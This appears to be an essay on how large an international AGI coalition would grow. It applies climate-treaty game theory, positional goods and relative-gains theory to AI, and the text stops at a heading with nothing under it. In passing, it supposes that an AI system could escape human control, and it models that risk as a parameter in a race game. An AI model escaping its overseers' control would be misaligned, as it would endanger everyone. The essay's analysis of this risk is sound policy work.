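# Positional value in advanced AI and the size of the coalitions that share it

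## Clubs, treaties and the question of size

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. In a joint AGI project, several governments sponsor and oversee the development of AGI. The main alternatives are a single government's programme, or private companies working under regulation. Current proposals start with few members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding states, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reported in December the launch of a European AI laboratory with seven member countries.

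A project with more members has more money and talent to draw on, and makes it harder for any single government to use the result to make itself a dictator. It also has more bureaucracy and more places from which secrets can leak. Forethought, a research organisation, weighs all of this when it compares an international project with a purely American one. States outside the project have the most at stake. They would have little control over AGI or its benefits, and Forethought thinks that at worst they risk losing all power over their own affairs.

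Since the early 1990s, economists have studied how many states would join a coalition, though they were concerned with pollution rather than AI.

### Why few states join a treaty

A stable climate is a public good, so once somebody provides it, even those who paid nothing have it. A state that stays out of a climate treaty free-rides by enjoying the climate that the members pay for. A government can tax free-riders within its own country, but nobody can tax states that free-ride. An injured state may take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but Barrett (1995) pointed out in *The economics of international agreements* that no one can force the offender to defend itself there or to bear the punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would be better off leaving and no outsider would be better off joining.

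In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concludes that treaties of this sort achieve little when many countries share the resource, which is when they are most needed.

A small game from Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows why. Five identical countries each choose whether to cut pollution. A country that cuts pays 4 and gives each of the five, itself included, a benefit of 3. A country acting alone will not cut, since it would pay 4 to get back 3. If all five cut, each receives 15 and pays 4, for a net gain of 11.

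Suppose the countries can sign a treaty whose members do whatever is best for them as a group. A single member would not cut. Two members would both cut, because each then gets 6 − 4 = 2 instead of 0. The three outsiders don't cut and get 6 each. None of them will sign, because a third member would get only 9 − 4 = 5. Neither member will leave, because the other would then stop cutting too and both would get 0. The treaty therefore stays at two members, and the five countries together get 22 out of a possible 55.

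The same reasoning gives the size of a stable treaty in general. If a cut costs the country making it c and brings every country d, members find cutting worthwhile only when there are more than c/d of them. The stable size is the smallest whole number above c/d. At that size, the treaty collapses if any member leaves, so they all stay. With one more member, the treaty would survive a departure, so someone leaves. The following examples keep the benefit at 3 and raise the cost.

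| Cost of cutting | Gain to each country if all five cut | Countries that sign | Joint gain under the treaty | Joint gain if all five cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 14 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bottom row is the only one in which everybody signs, and there is almost nothing to gain by signing there. This is the small-coalition paradox, in which self-enforcing treaties attract few members when cooperation would gain most. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) is the source of the name, but the result is about twenty years older.

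The result doesn't depend on the choice being all-or-nothing. In his report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, Barrett let ten countries choose how much to cut, with costs that rise as the square of the cut. Without a treaty, each country earns 3,800. The stable treaty has three members, who earn 4,600 each, while the seven outsiders earn 6,200 each. A fourth member would earn 5,600, less than the 6,200 it earns outside, so no fourth country signs. If all ten signed, each would earn 20,000.

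A larger treaty is harder to sustain because each member has to cut more. In this example, a country on its own cuts 40 units. In a treaty of three it cuts 120, and in a treaty of ten it cuts 400, because the members now count the benefit to all ten. Nordhaus describes the same problem with carbon prices: each new member pushes the agreed price further above what any country would choose for itself, so a deserter saves more by leaving. The remaining members then cut a little less, but the deserter still benefits from their cuts. With identical countries, he finds that only coalitions of two or three are stable, however many countries there are.

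The Montreal Protocol, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an obvious counterexample because nearly every country has joined it. Barrett replies that the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have banned the chemicals even if no other did, so cooperation added little. He adds that the protocol restricts trade between parties and non-parties, which makes staying out expensive.

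The more serious disagreement is about what happens after a country leaves. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the pessimistic thesis with an optimistic one, in which a treaty of all countries is stable. The optimists assume that the whole agreement collapses when one country leaves. In the five-country game, a deserter would then get 0 instead of 11, so nobody would desert. But the remaining four could still earn 8 each by carrying on, and it is hard to see why they would give that up to punish the fifth. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) sets that doubt aside and objects that a theory in which every country joins does little to explain why, in practice, some don't. Barrett's version has its own weakness, since the number of signatories depends on the shape of the costs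 and benefits. Of the four shapes he tried, one gave no signatories and another gave anything from none to every country. The figure of two or three signatories therefore does not hold generally, though the link between large gains and small treaties is more robust.

### A benefit that outsiders cannot have

All of these problems arise because outsiders benefit for free from what the members produce. The natural remedy is to give members something that outsiders do not get. Economists call this a club good, which many can share, like a public good, but from which the providers can exclude others. A club is a coalition that produces such goods for its members. Nordhaus gives golf courses and military alliances as examples.

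Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, proposed attaching a club good to a climate treaty. They started from an environmental agreement that would benefit everyone but that free-riding would undo, and tied it to an agreement on joint research. Members pool their results and avoid duplicating work, and a country that refuses to cut its pollution loses access to the research.

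In the five-country game, a small benefit reserved for members is enough to bring every country into the treaty. A country that quits a treaty of five goes from 11 to 12, because it saves a cost of 4 and gives up a benefit of 3. It gains the same 1 from quitting a treaty of any size, provided the other members would keep cutting without it. If members also share research worth 2 to each of them, and keep it from outsiders, staying in a treaty of five brings 13 and leaving brings 12. Outsiders then sign one after another until all five are in.

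Carraro and Siniscalco found the same in a fuller model. According to Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, they gave a single numerical example in which the grand coalition (all the players) is stable, assuming that none of the members' research leaks to outsiders. Rubio notes that they did not work out how much the countries gained by it. That omission matters because, under the paradox, large treaties are possible but bring only small gains. In 2006 Barrett returned to the problem with a breakthrough technology that was a pure public good, and again found that membership could grow only where the agreement did not make all countries much better off.

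Rubio's own model gives a more hopeful result. Some research leaks, but less to outsiders than to members, and members choose their research spending jointly. If pollution does enough damage to justify a technology that eliminates emissions, and leakage is modest, every country joins, because a country that leaves loses much of the benefit of the others' research and has to spend more on its own. The gains can then be large. Together, these results suggest that exclusion cures free-riding, and that it works better the less outsiders can pick up.

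(There is a harsher remedy, which is to penalise outsiders directly. Nordhaus would put a uniform tariff on whatever non-members sell to the club, and he calculates that a fairly low one would bring in most countries so long as the agreed carbon price is no higher than about $50 a ton.)

On this reasoning, AGI looks like an easy case. The governments that run a joint project can decide who uses the system, and access would be worth far more to a member than a share in clean energy research. Few states would prefer to stay out, hoping to benefit without contributing. If free-riding were the only obstacle, a joint AGI project ought to grow to include nearly every state.

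### Who decides on new members

That conclusion depends on open membership, the assumption in most of the treaty models that any state may join if it wants to. Finus treats this as the standard assumption and compares it with exclusive membership, under which existing members must approve new ones, either by majority or unanimously. The difference hardly matters for a pollution treaty. In Barrett's ten-country example, a member's earnings rise with every accession, from 4,000 in a treaty of two to 20,000 in a treaty of ten, so no member has any reason to turn an applicant away.

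A club good may give members a reason to keep others out. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, point out in a footnote that shared research lets members produce more cheaply than their competitors. This advantage shrinks as more countries share the technology, and the research brings diminishing returns. A member's payoff can then rise with the first few accessions and fall with later ones. The best size for the members may therefore be smaller than the number of states that want to join. In that case the world divides into states that cooperate, states that would like to cooperate but are kept out, and states that prefer to free-ride. In their example of a climate treaty, every extra signatory still brings cleaner air, which is a reason to admit it. A club formed mainly for the production advantage would have less reason to admit new members.

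Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club. Members must have a resource they can share, each must gain from the arrangement, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders without much burden on themselves, and none should want to leave. A joint AGI project could meet all four with three members or with thirty, and none of the conditions concerns whether members want others to join.

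How a new member would affect those already in an AGI club depends on what they value. A state's absolute gains are what it gains regardless of other states, and its relative gains are what it gains compared with them. A cure for a disease is mostly an absolute gain, since it is worth about as much to the French if the Germans have it too. Military superiority is a relative gain, and realists in international relations hold that states must care a great deal about relative gains in a world without a common government. AGI offers some gains of each kind. A good's positional value is the part of its worth that depends on others having less of it, and each new member of an AGI club would reduce that value a little for existing members.

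Exclusion solves the free-rider problem but may create another, because incumbents might refuse outsiders who want to join. The coalition would then stay small for a reason unrelated to free-riding. Each new member may also bring money, chips, talent or safety from a rival project, though, and incumbents have to weigh these benefits against the standing they lose. Does a coalition that can exclude outsiders from its AI stop growing early, and if so, at how many members?

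## Which benefits of advanced AI depend on others not having them

The case for a small coalition depends on which benefits of advanced AI are positional, and on how much they matter compared with the benefits that incumbents could share without loss.

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why economic growth had disappointed people in rich countries. A 1977 review in The Harvard Crimson illustrated the idea with a man in a circus crowd who stands on tiptoe for a better view, until everyone does the same and nobody sees better than before.

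Hirsch never clearly defined positional goods, and later writers use the term in different ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes him to mean scarce goods whose supply is hard to increase without losing quality, such as Old Master paintings, leadership jobs and undiscovered tourist destinations. In 2006, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defined a positional good as one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it the owner has relative to others. Education is one of their examples, since a degree helps an applicant less when all the other applicants have one too.

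AI software is not positional in Hirsch's sense, because anyone who has a model can copy it at almost no cost. Hirsch's son Donald made a similar point in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, writing that knowledge can be the ultimate positional good where it is power, but that whatever people can reduce to data can now be sent around the world for free. The power that AI gives some states over others stays scarce, so the second definition fits better.

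In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, Pagano sorts goods by how one person's consumption affects everyone else. With a private good, such as a sandwich, others get nothing. With a public good, they get the same amount. With a purely positional good, they lose the same amount, as when one football team's three-point lead is another's three-point deficit. Some goods benefit one group but can harm another. Pagano's example is national security, which all of a country's citizens enjoy but which may make the citizens of a rival country less secure. He concludes that people produce too little of public goods and too much of positional ones. Climate treaties are meant to address the first problem, and an arms race is an example of the second.

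### Sorting the benefits

One way to sort the expected benefits of advanced AI is by what a state with a given benefit would lose if a rival got it too.

| Benefit | What the holder loses if a rival gets it too | Positional part |
|---|---|---|
| Military superiority | The superiority itself | Nearly all |
| Leverage from controlling access to AI | The threat of cutting others off, since they can go elsewhere | Nearly all |
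| Monopoly profits | Most of the profit, as competition lowers prices | Nearly all |
| Offensive cyber capability | Safety from retaliation in kind | Large |
| Cyber defence | Leverage over the rival, but not its own protection | Some |
| Economic growth | Some military and diplomatic weight, but not its own income | Some |
| Medicines and scientific results | Very little | Small |
| Accident prevention | Nothing, and it becomes safer itself | None |

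The ordering is rough, and it would look different for an ally, whose military strength may add to the holder's own.

Monopoly profits from AI are positional even when the savings it produces are not. If only one country's firms can sell an AI that designs aircraft, they can charge nearly as much as it saves the buyer. When a second seller appears, the price falls towards the cost of running the system. The saving is as large as before, but buyers now keep most of it.

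Many benefits of advanced AI depend only partly on others not having them. Suppose a state values a new system for defending its networks at 10, with 6 for stopping attacks and 4 for bargaining, since it can still threaten its rival's power grid while the rival can no longer threaten its own. If the rival then installs the same system, the first state loses the 4 and keeps the 6. The first state's defences had already made the rival worse off, even if nobody ever attacked it, because its own threats no longer worked.

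Medicine also has some positional value. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, the political scientist James Fearon mentions the danger to a state's own population as one deterrent to using biological weapons. A state with a vaccine that nobody else had would not have that worry. In most cases, though, a country is better off if its neighbours are vaccinated, because fewer infections cross the border.

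Unlike military superiority, accident prevention is more valuable to a state when other states have it too. If an AI system that escapes human control would endanger everybody, each state gains when the others' systems are safe, and a state that finds a way to make its own AI safer has a strong reason to share the method. Fearon sees a similar common interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and compares it with the interest the United States and the Soviet Union came to share in stopping the spread of nuclear arms. But the free-rider problem arises here too, because a state can benefit from others' efforts without contributing its own.

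### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers what the US government might offer other states in return for agreements on AI. Its distinction between benefit-sharing and power-sharing matches this sorting fairly closely. Benefit-sharing gives the recipient something that does little to change the balance of power between it and the provider, while power-sharing changes that balance. Giving money, medical technology or monitored access to a model that the provider can switch off is usually benefit-sharing. Giving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run it freely), offensive weapons or a veto over how the most advanced systems are developed is power-sharing.

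Justen calls the line between sharing benefits and sharing power fuzzy. Enough money, given irrevocably, starts to look like power. A seat on an ethics commission is a share of control if it carries a real say over deployment, and otherwise a courtesy. Justen lists defensive technology, including missile defence, among the benefits a provider could share, but warns elsewhere that improved missile defence could upset long-standing deterrence. The recipient also matters, since missile defence may change little if a small ally has it but would weaken the provider's own deterrent if a rival did.

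Justen doubts that incumbents can always keep the positional benefits and secure other states' cooperation by sharing the rest. A state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme may worry that the provider will later break the agreement and keep a powerful technology to itself. A promise of cheap medicines would not ease that worry, but a share of control might. The states whose cooperation matters most may therefore hold out for a share of control, which is what incumbents least want to give.

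### Would the first state to build AGI dominate the rest?

How positional AGI would be overall depends heavily on the top row of the table. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument that AGI could provide such a lead, then disputes it. The reasoning is that large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up research and growth, and a state far ahead in wealth and technology would then gain a large military lead. If AI also speeds up AI research, even a small initial lead could grow. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this idea became popular among American policymakers along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. If the idea is right, a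 state that shared AGI with a rival would lose most of the benefit of having it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very advanced AI might well overwhelm a rival with only today's AI but not one that is slightly behind. They imagine numbered levels of capability, where domination might require being at level 30 while everyone else is at level 15. Such a lead would be hard to get, because a state that is behind can steal the leader's model weights or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's (distillation). If it fears being left defenceless, it can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

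Fearon has a different objection, which would hold even if the lead were large. A nuclear-armed state that can still retaliate after being attacked is almost impossible to conquer. To change this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same moment, in thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, while the target adds decoys. Even if a defence stopped every missile, the enemy could deliver a bomb in other ways. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its neighbours and the United States cannot safely invade it and have not been able to make it stop building weapons.

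This argument does not apply to states without nuclear weapons, which are the great majority. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI on the battlefield might seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident than Fearon about deterrence itself. They argue that AI might make submarines and warheads much easier to find, and that even the impression that a rival could find them might undermine deterrence.

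A third group of sceptics doubts that there is one race to win. Colin Kahl, in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), divides the contest between the United States and China into several: the most capable models, the chips and data centres, the technology and standards that the rest of the world adopts, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one does not guarantee leading in another. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in some areas. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, thinks the two superpowers are in a winner-takes-all race, but other states can get AI good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, though they will depend somewhat on whoever supplies it.

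Splitting AI competition into several contests does not necessarily make AI less positional, though. Only one country's standards can be dominant, and a larger share of the world's advanced chips for one country means a smaller share for the others. But in Kahl's picture there is no single overwhelming prize, and each side has something to bargain with, which reduces the other's leverage.

Quick diffusion is a more direct challenge, since it would make any advantage brief. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and predicts that rivals will replicate AGI too. A short lead in AI could still matter more than a short lead in bombs, mainly because an AI might help design its successor and an atomic bomb cannot.

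### The winner's advantage in a race to superintelligence

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field) or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk that its system escapes control. Both states then lose C, which can be greater than 1 because losing control may be much worse than winning is good.

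Suppose two states are equally capable, there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is more than 0.5 when C is below about 1.6, so the state prefers to race. When C is higher, it prefers to pause if its rival does.

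Depending on C, W and the gap between the two states, there are four possible strategic worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause. In Preemption both race. In Trust each state pauses if it is sure the other will, and races if it expects the other to race. In Subversion the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the trailing state races because that is its best chance of catching up. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the range of C for each world.

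| Chances of winning if both pause | W | Preemption | In between | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | C below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.7 | C below 0.8 | Trust, 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 88% and 12% | 1 | C below 1.4 | Subversion, 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |
| 88% and 12% | 0.7 | C below 0.6 | Subversion, 0.6 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage (W) lowers every threshold for pausing, so states will pause to avoid a less frightening catastrophe. If W is 0, states have no reason to race, because the loser does as well as the winner and racing only adds danger.

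Roussel and colleagues assume values of W rather than estimate them. They also expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause. The greater difficulty for a club is that W combines two reasons a loser may get nothing. The prize may be power over the loser, or the winner may have kept its medicines to itself. If the winner is withholding medicines, it could share them and lose almost nothing, and W would fall. If the prize is power over the loser, the winner can lower W only by giving up some of that power.

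### The present lead

Most figures on the size of the leading country's lead compare American and Chinese models. They do not agree well, partly because they measure different things.

In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a chatbot ranking, according to Stanford University's AI Index (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, which uses its own measure, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The most recent estimate, however, is that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, as Ahmed reported on 27 November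 in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026).

Months are the more useful unit here because they measure how long a leader would have a capability to itself. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. A nine-month gap would therefore be a return to the usual range. Epoch AI also finds that models with freely downloadable weights have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. At these average lags, a capability that is exclusive today would be widely available within a year.

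Comparisons of released models can miss government projects, which need not release anything. Countries with equally good models can also differ in power if one has more computing capacity. By Kahl's figures, American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies about 10%, so with identical models the American side could run about seven times as many copies. Much of the positional advantage therefore comes from chips for now. Because their supply takes years to expand, chips are closer than software to Hirsch's original idea of a positional good.

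### What would make the positional part larger or smaller

The positional part of AI's benefits would be large if AI greatly accelerated AI research. A seven-month lead might then widen until rivals could not catch up, and admitting a rival to the coalition early would give up a chance of lasting dominance. If progress brings diminishing returns and distillation and theft stay easy, the lead disappears in months whatever the coalition does, so turning applicants away protects very little.

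The positional value of advanced AI also depends on who would be excluded. If Fearon is right, military superiority gives limited leverage over a rival with secure nuclear forces. It may give a great deal over a hostile state without them. Friendly states do not expect to threaten one another, so even military AI may have little positional value among them, although they would still compete for profits and influence.

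Positional benefits can also become a smaller share of the total even if they stay just as large. If AGI cures common diseases and makes every coalition member several times richer, losing some leverage matters little by comparison. A high risk of catastrophe also makes positional benefits relatively less important, because every state then has more to gain from safety than from being first.

Governments would have to judge this before they knew the answers. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. The same applies to coalition membership, because incumbents who believe that AGI brings world domination will guard it closely even if it doesn't.

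## How concern for relative gains changes a state's choice

Incumbents who share AGI lose its positional benefits, and how much this matters to them depends on the weight they put on relative gains. International relations scholars debated that weight through the late 1980s and the 1990s, while trying to explain why states often don't cooperate even when all of them would benefit.

Realists call the lack of a world government anarchy. With nobody to protect it, a state must consider that a partner may later become an enemy. Kenneth Waltz concluded in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states ask who will gain more from a deal, even when every party would gain something.

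Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this point against the liberals of the time. They accepted that no world government exists, but thought that the main obstacle to cooperation was cheating, which international institutions could discourage. Grieco answered that states may turn down even a deal that nobody can cheat on. A state will refuse or leave an arrangement that brings it large absolute gains if it believes that its partners are gaining more. He called states "defensive positionalists" because above all they want to stop others from pulling ahead of them.

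Liberals expect states to be keener on a joint project if it has both civilian and military uses, as a joint AGI project would, because it brings more gains in total. Realists such as Grieco expect states to be warier of it, because an unequal split of those gains would do more damage.

### Putting a number on the worry

Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. In words, take what the state gains and subtract k times the amount by which its partner gains more. If the state gains more than its partner, the gap adds to the value instead. Grieco thought that k is always above zero, even between allies, but that it is lower for allies with a common enemy. He expected it to be higher for a state in decline, and for gains that a partner could easily turn into military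 power.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to a state that expects to gain 25 while its partner gains 60. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. If k is 0.8, the deal is worth −3, so the state refuses.

Lieshout criticized Grieco for writing that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more, while using a formula in which it accepts many unequal deals. He also objected that Grieco ignored what happens if there is no deal. A state that expects a common enemy to destroy it otherwise will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does. Governments that expect a hostile rival to build AGI first are in a milder version of that position, and might accept partners they would otherwise keep out.

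Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, used a measure that comes to

U = V − rW

or one's own gain minus r times the other's. The relative-gains weight, r, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a state ignores what others gain, and at 1 it minds another state's gain as much as an equal loss of its own.

Grieco's and Snidal's formulas lead to the same choices. Grieco's can be written as (1 + k)V − kW, and dividing it by 1 + k gives Snidal's, V − rW, with r = k/(1 + k). A k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and Lieshout's k of 0.7 to an r of about 0.41.

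### How cooperation breaks down between two states

Suppose two states can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 4. If both defect, each gets 2. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3.

When neither state cares about relative gains, mutual cooperation is stable because a state that defects lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. Mutual defection is also stable, since a state that cooperates alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 0, so each state still has to trust the other to cooperate. The table gives the value of each outcome to a state as r rises.

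| r | Both cooperate | It alone defects | Neither cooperates | It alone cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Mutual cooperation loses value as r rises, because each state minds the other's payoff of 4. Defecting against a cooperator keeps its value of 3, because the other state gets nothing. Above r = 0.25, a state does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 1, even mutual cooperation is worth nothing. Equal terms do not remove the temptation to defect here, because a state that defects against a cooperator gains a lead of 3.

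Snidal concluded that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states and gives realists a good reason to treat international politics as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that this concern matters much less when the states were not already in a prisoner's dilemma, and even less when there are more than two states. In the example, the concern does not harm cooperation until r exceeds 0.25.

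Larger gains from cooperation also help. If mutual cooperation brought each state 10 instead of 4, it would last until r reached 0.7. States could then care a lot about their standing and still work together, which is encouraging if AGI would make all its owners much richer. But the reward for defecting could grow too. If mutual cooperation still brought each state 10 but a lone defector got 9 instead of 3, cooperation would fail once r passed 0.1. A state that expects to dominate the world by building AGI alone faces this kind of reward.

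### When states have reason to worry

The realist John Mearsheimer wrote that states must be motivated primarily by relative gains when they consider cooperating. He admitted that this might be false when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance when nuclear forces can survive a first strike. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), Robert Keohane, a leading liberal in the debate, and Lisa Martin accepted that states sometimes watch each other's gains but objected to the claim that they always do. Drawing on Mearsheimer's exception, they argued that the importance of relative gains depends on conditions such as the number of major powers and whether military technology favours attack or defence.

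They also thought that institutions could reduce the worry about relative gains. A government that knows little about its partners has to assume the worst, but an institution can tell it how the gains are being divided, for example by publishing what each ally spends on its forces.

Repetition can also sustain cooperation, unless concern for relative gains is too strong. Suppose the two states in the example play repeatedly with r at 0.5, and each stops cooperating for good if the other defects. A defector then gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round. Cooperating is the better choice if the state values the next round at least half as much as the present one. At r = 0.75 it must value the next round at least 80% as much, and at r = 1 no amount of patience is enough to make cooperating the better choice.

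Repeated interaction sustains cooperation only if a state that has been cheated can still retaliate. Miller (2025), *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, objects that the repeated game leaves out the possibility that one side eliminates the other, after which there is no next round. A decisive strategic advantage would have the same effect. Liberal remedies would therefore be weakest in the case governments fear most, in which a member uses what it learned from a joint project to break away and win outright.

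### Powell: the worry comes from the situation

Keohane and Mearsheimer disagreed about how much states care about relative gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints that states face and argued that their preferences need not differ. Miller compares states to firms. Economists assume that a firm wants to maximize profit whether it has a monopoly or a hundred competitors, and attribute differences in its behaviour to the market. Similarly, states that want only the most for themselves will watch a partner's gains closely if the partner could later turn those gains into force.

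In a small example, states A and B each hold land worth 5 and are considering a deal that would bring A 4 and B 6. Without a deal, each would gain 2. Afterwards, either state can attack the other, and the winner takes all the land. If both have gained equally, each has a 50% chance of winning, and each unit of lead raises the leader's chance by 10 percentage points. Neither state cares what the other gains.

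If they make the deal, B leads by 2 and would win a war 70% of the time. Suppose a war costs each side 1. By attacking, B can expect land worth 7, less the cost of 1, which is better than the 5 it already has. A would be left with 3 − 1 = 2 from the war and 4 from the deal, or 6 in all. Without the deal A would have 7, because B would not attack at even odds. A therefore turns down a deal that would have doubled its immediate gain. (B may not need to fight. Since A expects to be left with only 2 after a war, it might give up land worth almost 3 to avoid one.)

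Now suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 3. Attacking would bring B only 7 − 3 = 4, so it keeps the peace, and A accepts the deal and ends up with 9. A's preferences don't depend on the losses from war, but its behavior does. It behaves exactly like a state with an r above 0.5 when each side would lose less than 2, and as if it cared only about absolute gains when the loss would be greater.

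If Powell is right, r summarises a state's circumstances. Incumbents in an AI coalition would therefore have a much higher r towards a rival than towards a neighbour with whom war is unthinkable.

AI could also change those circumstances. Cheap autonomous weapons would reduce an attacker's casualties, and AI that weakened nuclear deterrence would make attacking less dangerous. Incumbents would then have more reason to keep AGI from any state that might turn hostile. AI that mainly improved the defence of networks, borders and missile launchers would have the opposite effect.

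A state's decision to attack depends as much on how far a lead in AI improves its odds of winning as on the cost of fighting. In the example, if each unit of lead raised B's chance of winning by 20 percentage points instead of 10, B would win 90% of the time and would attack at any cost below 4.

War between two states with secure nuclear forces would do enormous damage to both, so this reasoning predicts that they will care less about relative gains than their rivalry would suggest. But military technology may change after a coalition has shared its model weights, and existing members cannot take the weights back. A cautious government might therefore decide whether to admit new members as if attackers will soon suffer little damage, even if they would suffer a great deal today.

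### Hard bargaining can look the same

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains can block a deal that would benefit everyone only if two conditions hold. The states must be unable to commit to not using their relative gains to extract more later, and unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of power.

In the example with A and B, the states could divide the gains evenly if B gave 1 of its 6 to A. Each would then gain 5, neither would have a lead, and both would end up with 10 instead of the 7 they get without a deal. Fearon complained that realists had not explained why states could not do this. Grieco answered that real states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible that they could routinely solve the problem by bargaining.

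AI makes Grieco's answer more persuasive, because equal access to a model does not bring equal gains when some members have far more chips. To keep the balance as it was, members would have to share chips too, or limit how much each of them uses the model. They would also have to guess who will gain most from a technology that does not exist yet. Fearon accepts that risk-averse states that cannot predict their relative gains might prefer no deal to any division.

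Fearon's own explanation for many failed or delayed agreements is simpler. States usually have several possible deals to choose from, all better than no deal, and each state wants the one that gives it the larger share. In his model, two states that care only about their own gains choose between two deals, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give way.

Suppose two states are choosing between two deals. One would bring the first state 60 a year and the second 40, the other would reverse these figures, and each state loses 10 a year until they agree. If they don't settle at once, the average delay under Fearon's formula is two years when both discount the future at 10% a year, four years at 5%, and ten years at 2%. Patient states are better at keeping agreements, as in the repeated game, but they also have more to gain by holding out for good terms. The same is true of states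 that expect the terms to last. The founding treaty of an AGI project might settle who controls the technology for decades, so governments would have good reason to bargain hard over it.

A state's ability to hold out is limited when more than two states are negotiating, because the others may go ahead without it. During the talks that led to the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the way for the European single market, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own whenever negotiations with Britain stalled.

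(Miller goes further than Fearon. He argues that all gains are relative when states bargain over how to divide something, and gives the example of the 1993 agreement between China and India, which confirmed a border that China had largely imposed. This is true of land, and it would be true of votes on the board of an AGI project. It is much less true of medicines.)

It can be hard to tell a state that wants better terms from one that fears its partner's growing power, because both turn down deals that would leave them better off and complain that the other side is getting too much. One test would be to offer the reluctant state 1 more and its partner 2 more. A state that is only haggling would prefer this to the old offer, while a state with an r above 0.5 would not. An applicant to an AI coalition may win over incumbents who are holding out for better terms by offering money, chips or talent,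 but incumbents who fear what the applicant would do with AGI will want some limit on its power first.

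## How much weight people and states give to relative gains

Theory alone does not establish how large the relative-gains weight, r, is. Political scientists have looked for evidence in people's answers to questions about hypothetical deals and in data on which countries trade with each other.

### What students preferred

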